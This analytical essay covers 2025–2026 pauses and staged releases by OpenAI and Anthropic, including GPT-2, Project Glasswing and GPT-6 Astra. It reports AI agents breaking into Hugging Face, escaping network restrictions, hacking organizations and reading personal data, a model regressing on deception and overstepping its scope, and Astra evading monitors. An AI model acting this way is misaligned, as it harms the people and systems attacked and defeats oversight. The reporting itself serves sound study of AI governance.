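Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic several times withheld a model, launched one only with stricter safeguards, or paused training. A company may do this because a model has met a condition in an earlier written commitment. It may also decide that waiting is wise when it could have gone ahead without breaking a promise. The difference matters to rivals because they can plan around a rule, whereas they would have to guess what a company will decide later.

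### Two launches in 2025

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would delay publishing the weights of a new language model, which it had planned to release the following week. OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and he did not know how long this would take. He explained that nobody could recall the weights once they were public.

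OpenAI's framework already barred it from releasing a model above the High threshold without sufficient safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so in practice gpt-oss had to be below High without them. OpenAI's researchers checked this by training a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. An internal safety group concluded that even this copy was below the threshold. Outside experts commented on the method, but OpenAI made the decision. It published gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks late.

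The framework therefore set the standard the model had to meet, but Altman chose to take the extra time. It is unclear how much of the delay the tests required, because OpenAI had already postponed the model in June for reasons it did not connect with safety. The company gave no estimate of the delay's cost, but it can't have lost much in direct sales because the model was free to download.

Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 is a clearer example of a commitment taking effect. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards to a new model unless its staff could show the model was far enough below each threshold. According to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*, the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but activated its AI Safety Level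 3 controls as a precaution. It did not think the less capable Sonnet 4, launched the same day, needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan as saying the company was concerned because its modelling suggested that a user might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

Anthropic treated the model as dangerous, as its rule required, although nobody had proved that it was. The rule blocked release only if the required controls were missing. Anthropic itself judged both the model and the controls. The controls were ready on launch day, so the public saw no delay, but it is unclear whether the company would have launched earlier without the rule.

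The controls have a continuing downside. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote in October 2026 that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers.

Anthropic kept the commitment in force when it launched Opus 4, but an older one, which it dropped in March 2025, might have delayed the launch. The older commitment required Anthropic to define the tests for its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Anthropic launched Opus 4 without publishing those tests, though it said it had ruled out the model needing the fourth level. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4.

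### The Hugging Face incident and the August suspension

In both 2025 cases, the developers were worried that people might misuse a model. In 2026, developers mostly stopped because of what models had done during training and testing.

Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data for download, disclosed in mid-July 2026 that somebody had broken into its data processing systems. About a week after the intrusion was detected, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

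The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR published the findings of its investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers.

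After the incident, OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to its report *Path to Astra*, the company stopped this training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's framework explains part of this, since its duties at the Critical threshold apply during development, and on 7 August the company had said that Astra might have reached that threshold. But OpenAI had published no rule that a break-in by its own agents would stop training. It decided to stop only after the break-in, and it also decided when its controls were good enough to restart. METR's findings came out two days before the largest run resumed, but it was examining what had happened and had no power to approve the restart.

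OpenAI published no figure for the cost of the suspension. It launched GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting the largest run, so the suspension did not delay its flagship for long. Any longer delay presumably affected later models, which outsiders could not have known were coming.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, halting training, testing and tool-using internal work with its most capable models after an agent in a training run used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reports differ on the trigger. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) followed OpenAI's account of the training run. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI's later statements support the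 first version, although the earlier incidents may well have made the company quicker to act.

This pause covered more than a promise about release would have, because OpenAI also stopped internal use, at least where the models could act through tools. Its framework may have required such a pause, since Astra had reached Critical and an escape suggests that the safeguards during development were inadequate. But OpenAI seems to have presented the pause as a response to the incident, and it said only that it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which left the company to judge when that condition was met.

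The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI made this public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them move between systems, communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from, and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting agents down. It then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, "11 days" after the pause began, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

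These are reasonable grounds for resuming, but they come from OpenAI itself. According to The Tribune, the company said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. A harder route could still exist, or one that the monitors would notice only afterwards. An agent's failure to escape is also limited evidence, because training resumed in order to produce more capable agents, which might succeed.

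No outsider had confirmed that the defences worked. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but The Straits Times noted that the two groups had not verified the repairs. Their review shows that outsiders with access could find holes in OpenAI's monitoring, but it was separate from the September work, so it doesn't show that the pause ended too early.

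OpenAI lost eleven days of training and some internal use of its best models, and did not estimate the value of either. During the pause, its staff tested their defences and found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one.

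### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, news emerged that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned. Reuters (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the model had regressed on deception in internal tests and did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior.

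Of these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what people usually imagine a conditional release commitment to be. OpenAI tested the finished model, disliked the results and withheld it. However, no published threshold appears to have required this. OpenAI's thresholds mainly concern dangerous skills such as hacking, whereas the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to use the skills it had.

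OpenAI itself judged whether to release the update, and it announced no condition or date for ending the hold. It had not released the update by the end of November. The cost is unknown, but OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only what customers would have paid for the improvement. This is probably one reason withholding an update is easier than withholding a company's first model of a new generation.

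### Anthropic's summer pause

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had hacked three organizations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

Anthropic suspended certain hacking tests on unreleased models and stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, but did not pause all training, according to the prospectus it filed in late October for its initial public offering (IPO). NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the filing also described how four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model working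 on an impossible task found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to somebody else's system, changed the settings and read an individual's personal data.

Anthropic blamed the incident on a test environment mistakenly left connected to the internet during tests with an outside partner. It said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight. The company decided for itself when to resume and did not say what the pause had cost. An incident, rather than a published threshold, had prompted the pause, as with OpenAI's August suspension.

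### The announcement of 30 November

Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft of the weights and other intellectual property. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei explained the delay in an essay. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

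He said another purpose was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions and values. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic was using the time to set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights and to review its training data. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to work on safety and security. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

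Amodei wrote that Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." He did not tie that decision to a test that outsiders could check. The delay also does not seem to follow from the commitments in Anthropic's policy, which depend on the company's lead or on how careful its competitors are.

He also announced a hold on releases, but press accounts of it conflict. Nolan described a pause in releasing Anthropic's next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opened by describing a six-week delay to the release of its latest model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* said Anthropic was putting off "some" frontier models. CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, treated the hold on releases and the training delay as separate decisions.

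Amodei's statement, which Johnson quotes further down, supports CNN's account on most points. Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic had found that these classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The six weeks and the January date apply to training. The hold on releases covers new frontier models as a class and has no set end date, lasting until the classifiers are good enough. "Some" refers to the launches that Anthropic had postponed as a result.

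In the same passage, Amodei mentions that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company kept testing it and strengthened its monitoring. He does not name the model there or say how long the limits lasted. This is a rare example of a developer admitting that it restricted its own use of a model.

Amodei wrote only that the hold on releases was recent, so its start date is less clear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, limiting Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website. Scripps News also mentions recent updates to the two lines of models. If the hold began after 9 November, it had lasted three weeks at most when Amodei announced it. If it began earlier, Anthropic must have exempted Fable 5.2, perhaps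 because it regarded the model as an update to an existing product. The release of Mythos 5.2 is consistent with either date, since the hold applies only to general release.

Some people doubted that the training delay was a sacrifice. One post quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and then presenting this as moral restraint. Outsiders can't easily refute the charge because they can't tell a deliberate delay from a missed schedule. The prospectus is some evidence against it, since Anthropic disclosed the delay there a month before the essay, gave security as the reason, and could be sued by investors if the statement were false. But the filing doesn't rule out that Anthropic was also behind schedule.

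Amodei (2026) described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as part of a strategy to set an example that competitors will feel pressure to follow. He wrote that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable," but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also described a trial 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors, and proposed laws that would bind every developer.

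### What waiting cost

Developers seldom estimate what they lose by delaying a release. The closest to a measurement is Amodei's account of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Anthropic first had these models in February 2026 and made them generally available only in June, after limiting them to a small group working on cyber defence. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote in an October post that Constantin reported on.

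Later events allow a rough estimate of that chunk. In early October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. This was about eight months after Anthropic first had such models and about four months after it began selling them generally. On this one skill, then, Anthropic held back general sale for around half of the time before a close rival appeared. But Amodei had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice, since he was defending his company against a critic who doubted its commitment to safety, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how large the lead was.

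The competitive effect of the six-week training delay likewise depends on the size of the lead. Amodei puts the leading American companies a few months apart. If that gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Amodei also wrote that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that lead.

A pause gives up more progress when research is moving faster. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. At that rate, a six-week halt to all research would give up as much progress as a twelve-week halt a year before. However, Business Today reported that Anthropic would continue smaller-scale internal research and development, which may improve the delayed model once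 training begins. Anthropic will therefore probably lose less than six weeks of progress, though the staff who moved to safety work can no longer spend that time improving capabilities.

Each further week of the hold on general releases loses Anthropic sales and gives competitors time to win over customers. Unlike a model the company hasn't trained yet, a finished one could be earning money now, and its training is already paid for. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, and Anthropic devoted about 94 pages to them, so the warning confirms that there is a cost but doesn't show how large it is.

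Competition continued in the meantime. In September, a week after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's momentum since GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Unless its lead is large enough to absorb the delay, a company that waits under these conditions is in much the same position as the lab whose rival releases in the two-lab game.

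### The share price on the day

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement. There were other reasons for the price to rise, so the gain does not show that investors saw no cost in waiting.

The shares were already recovering from a steep fall. Anthropic had sold them at $83 in the IPO, and on 19 November, their first day of trading, they reached $115.10. By 25 November they had fallen as low as $73.85, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They then gained 10.98 percent on the Friday before the essay. On the Monday, the Nasdaq Composite index also rose, by 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed the rise to a continuing rebound in AI companies. The effect of one essay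 is very hard to isolate when the share price moves this much from day to day.

Investors had also known about the training delay for a month. The news on 30 November was mainly the hold on releases, the January date and Amodei's proposals for legislation. Investors may have liked the proposals, because a law that slowed every developer could protect Anthropic's position even if waiting alone would damage it. There were also rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them and some experts thought they were overblown, but Nolan noted that they had circulated widely in the industry.

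Even if the essay did raise the share price, waiting could still have a cost. Investors might expect the company to lose some sales this winter but gain more later by avoiding a disaster or earning the trust of large customers. The share price combines these and many other expectations, so a price that rose by 15.9 percent might have risen by 18 percent without the delay.

### Commitments and decisions

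The table counts Anthropic's training delay and its hold on releases separately, because they apply to different models and end on different conditions.

| Case | Condition published in advance? | Who judged | What would end the hold | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Yes | Anthropic | Stricter safeguards in place | No visible delay | Strict filters that rivals use to win customers |
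| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Partly: the High threshold | OpenAI, with outside comments on its method | Further safety tests | About three weeks | No figure; the model was free |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Partly: duties at the Critical threshold | OpenAI | Better security | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | No figure |
| OpenAI's training, testing and internal use, September 2026 | Arguably, under the same duties | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days | No figure |
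| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No known threshold | OpenAI | Not announced | No release by the end of November | No figure |
| Anthropic's riskier training and hacking tests, summer 2026 | No | Anthropic | Anthropic's judgment | Several weeks | No figure |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run, 2026 | No | Anthropic | Satisfaction with safety and security progress | At least six weeks | Possibly a large part of its lead |
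| Anthropic's new frontier models, general release, 2026 | No | Anthropic | Better misuse classifiers | Open-ended | Lost sales, no figure |

In only one of the eight cases did an advance commitment clearly take effect, and Anthropic still launched that model with no visible delay. In three others, a framework set a threshold or a duty, but OpenAI also relied on a new decision. The remaining four appear to be decisions the companies made at the time.

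Defenders of flexible policies can point out that the companies stopped more often than their published rules required, and for dangers they had not foreseen when writing those rules. No threshold written in 2023, for example, was designed with a swarm of agents attacking Hugging Face in mind. The frameworks may also have helped indirectly, by giving the companies staff whose job was to run tests and raise concerns.

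The opposing argument is that others cannot rely on a decision made at the time. OpenAI could have ended its September pause after three days, and Anthropic can lift its hold on releases whenever it judges its classifiers good enough. In the two-lab game, a lab has little reason to wait in return for a pause that its rival can end without notice. The developer made the decision in the known cases, except for a government suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, so these cases also provide little evidence of how a commitment would work if someone else decided when its condition was met.

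The eight cases are also not a fair sample, because a developer can withhold a model without telling anyone. It may retrain a model that failed a test and release only the repaired version, or keep a strong model for its own researchers. Amodei mentioned the limits on one model's internal use in passing, and only after Anthropic had imposed them. Freedom Bunker repeats a claim by people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic that both companies have models far more capable than anything they sell and too dangerous to release. The claim may be exaggerated, but if it is even partly true, the table omits the most important decisions to withhold a model.

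Incidents that might have justified a hold can also stay hidden. According to KTVU, Google disclosed only in September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

The missing cases could change the count in either direction. Companies have more reason to publicize a voluntary sacrifice than a model they withheld for commercial advantage. But the effect of a commitment that works well may also be invisible to the public. If a developer's staff know that a model can't be released without a certain safeguard, they will try to finish the safeguard in time, and outsiders won't learn that the rule would otherwise have stopped the launch.

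## What staged releases have revealed

When a developer keeps a model to itself, only its staff and testers can find out how it behaves. In a staged release, outsiders start using the model while the developer is still deciding how much more access to give. Each stage lets the developer observe the model in use, and is most valuable when the developer learns something that could change the next stage.

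### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had built four versions and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. That month it released the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size). It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

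OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and to let outside researchers study the larger versions, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. They found people discussing misuse who seemed to know little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. A few people had explicit plans, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out.

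This method can detect only people who discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and that OpenAI could not easily observe them. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain selected the most readable news stories the model had written and asked people to judge them. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time, compared with around 75 percent for the two largest versions, which was statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. Without this selection, the two largest versions differed less from each other than the 355-million and 774-million versions did. This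 was useful evidence for the decision on the final release, because it suggested that the largest version would add little to what a propagandist could already do with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had published in August.

Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the copies produced text consistent with each ideology. The extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognize as machine-generated. OpenAI's simple detector was 88 percent accurate on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74 percent accurate on text from the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A more elaborate detector, whose code OpenAI released, was about 95 percent accurate on text from the largest version.

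OpenAI published the full model in November. It cited the minimal evidence of misuse, the benefits of the smaller versions (such as help with programming and grammar), and what it had learned from its partners. It also thought withholding the model no longer offered much protection, since motivated people could rebuild it from what OpenAI had already described and released. Students at Brown University had published a similar model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing his version after talking to researchers.

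The nine-month staged release produced findings that affected what OpenAI released alongside the model, including a detector and a collection of sample outputs. None of the findings stopped a stage of the release from going ahead. By the end, OpenAI also had less control, because others could carry out the final stage without it.

### From publishing weights to granting access

A developer that publishes weights can stage a release by model size, but cannot undo any of the steps. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative in which people use an AI system without receiving a copy. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets people send it requests over the internet. The developer must restrict what people can do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it.

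Structured access lets a developer stage a release by user and feature as well as by model size. The developer might start with a few testers or switch off fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), and can also monitor use and withdraw access. A forum post titled *Staged release* says this made the term vaguer. With GPT-2 it meant publishing a weaker version first, but it now covers almost any narrow release that precedes a wider one.

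According to the post, staging also probably adds little if each new model is only slightly better than those already public and the developer tests and monitors it well. Staging would matter more if developers tested and monitored their models badly, or once small improvements could make catastrophic misuse possible.

Structured access works only while the developer keeps control of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The leak ended the hosted-only stage before Stability AI could decide what to do next.

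### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The company said the model had found flaws in every major browser and operating system, and argued that a broad release would probably lead to a wave of attacks, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Its Project Glasswing program gave access to about 50 organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

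These organizations build or maintain software that many others rely on, so fixing its flaws also protects people who have never used the model. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Breakthrough* reported that Anthropic also wanted time to develop safeguards for later models of the same class. The independent programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

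*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported the first results. The partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not publish most of the details, because attackers might use them before everyone had installed the fixes.

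Anthropic disclosed more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. Of these, about 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. This count was early, since the software industry usually allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, many maintainers were already overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

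A laboratory test could have shown that Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws, but not that the people who repair software would become the bottleneck. The discovery of this bottleneck is probably the most useful thing anyone has learned from a staged release of a frontier model, and it affected Anthropic's next step. On 2 June, the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations, many of them in industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic planned to shift its help gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

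### From partners to the public

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 2 June it wrote that it had "yet to develop" such safeguards. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

The safeguards may have improved during that week, but another likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted less precision for Fable 5. In the earlier post, it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise enough not to interfere with legitimate work. Fable 5 passes suspicious requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than it wanted and that it had chosen them to release the model as soon as possible.

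It offered some evidence that the safeguards worked. Outsiders it paid to look for weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a broad range of requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking filters.

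The public release therefore resulted from tests of the safeguards, rather than from anything the partners reported about software repairs. It came only 18 days after Anthropic counted 75 patches for 530 flaws. Unpatched flaws are less of a concern if Fable 5 refuses to look for them, but a successful jailbreak would expose them.

By 10 August, Anthropic appeared to be easing some of Fable's restrictions, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Tightens Security Measures for Astra Model as Anthropic Eases Restrictions* (2026). Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce the number of harmless requests that the filters caught.

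### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and defined that level in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches it if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

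OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could act through software tools, and arranged for outside groups to test the model. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical and described some of the evidence. In assessments led by experts, Astra had broken out of the protected area where a hardened browser runs web pages, then executed commands on the computer itself. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

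The rollout began two days later with organizations in the Daybreak Access program, and OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also planned to extend the strongest hacking functions from the first small group of testers to more defenders through a second program, Daybreak Blue.

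Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout to the restricted release of Mythos and reported that businesses were getting the model first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. But Anthropic kept Mythos restricted for two months before a public release, whereas OpenAI planned to expand access beyond its first customers within days. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, few businesses could fix much in that time. The restriction on hacking functions probably matters more than the early access, because it can continue after everyone has the ordinary version.

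OpenAI's main findings about Astra came from tests before release and from the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI used hard tasks from the evaluation involved in that incident to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. In a simulation without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra tried in none.

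Observing Astra in use may be harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company was monitoring all outside use of the model that involved tools. It also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read. The model sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. If the monitors can miss what the model does, a period after launch with no detected incidents is weaker evidence of safety.

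### What 10,000 uses without an incident can show

Even with perfect monitoring, developers learn little about rare events from a small stage. Suppose early users run a model 10,000 times without a serious incident, and each use has the same independent chance p of causing one. The chance of seeing no incident is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent if p is 3 in 10,000 and smaller if p is higher. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

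If the public then uses the model 100 million times, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would lead to 30,000 serious incidents. To lower the limit to one expected incident, the developer would need about 300 million uses without a serious incident, three times as many as in the public release.

The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every incident. If it notices only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 60,000 incidents among the 100 million uses. The 10,000 uses may not be independent, either. If they come from 50 organizations, and the danger depends mainly on who is using the model, the developer has in effect observed only 50 users. The same method then shows only that fewer than about 6 percent of such organizations would cause an incident.

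Even that result applies only to organizations like those the developer chose. A bank trying to protect its customers will not use a model the way a criminal trying to rob them would, so a vetted group's use may not reveal what attackers would do, however extensive it is. Red-teamers can imitate attackers but may lack their patience or money.

Staged releases reveal common problems much more easily than rare ones. In Anthropic's early data, Fable 5's filters intervened in just under 5 percent of sessions, so 10,000 sessions would include nearly 500 with an intervention. Within weeks, Glasswing also exposed the shortage of people to repair software, because the shortage affected so many of the flaws. A developer can reasonably expect early users to reveal common problems like these, but it needs other evidence about rare disasters.

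### The case for staging and the case against

Even when a stage reveals little, it can give defenders a head start on repairing flaws before attackers get similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. But the head start helps only if people write and install patches, and many systems go unpatched long after a patch is available.

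Developers can also reverse a hosted release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers to comply, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It then restored access in steps. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

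OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 in this way, because people had already downloaded the weights. Even withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo all the effects of its release. Attackers still know about any flaws they found before the developer cut off access, and a rival may have used the model's answers to train its own. Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive as more customers depend on the model, which is a reason to look for problems early.

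One objection to staged release is that it gives privileged groups an advantage. Anthropic chose the second group of Glasswing partners because a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with limited access, but small hospitals and software companies must wait while large firms secure their systems. Researchers face a similar problem, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the question of how structured access programs can avoid deepening inequality between institutions.

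Early users may also be reluctant to criticize a developer that can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets a model early. As with the auditors in Gujarat, the developer would no longer choose who examined its product. The board could give access to people the developer might have avoided, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

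Commercial pressure may also shorten each stage. Anthropic openly wanted to start selling Fable 5 quickly, and Semafor described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative when it launched Astra. Neither fact proves that a company moved too early, but a developer under such pressure may treat the absence of problems as permission to continue, even when the stage was too small or too short to reveal them.

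### A proposal for a Glasswing standard

A 2026 forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, suggests making early access routine. The main AI companies and the government would agree on a standard group of organizations to receive each new model two or three months before the public. Each organization would regularly report whether it thought the model was safe. The reports would only be advisory at first, but they would build a record of which organizations judged models well.

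In a later phase, release might require approval from a large majority of the group. Or it might wait until organizations using the model were finding few new flaws in their software. If that wait were twice as long for the next model as it had been for Mythos, regulators would have a reason to tighten the rules.

A commenter objected that this would concentrate power. The developer would have to decide whom to trust, and in practice would choose organizations that were already powerful or had powerful friends. Capable attackers would work hard to pass the checks, while busy defenders might not bother. The commenter also pointed out that the public had received Fable, with many of its abilities restricted, rather than Mythos itself. If that became normal, the favored group would have a permanent advantage.

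The proposer replied that a few months of access was not a large advantage, that different groups could take turns, and that a company could monitor a few dozen organizations far more easily than the whole public. The commenter thought a few months was a significant part of a model's life, and doubted there would be enough trusted organizations to rotate.

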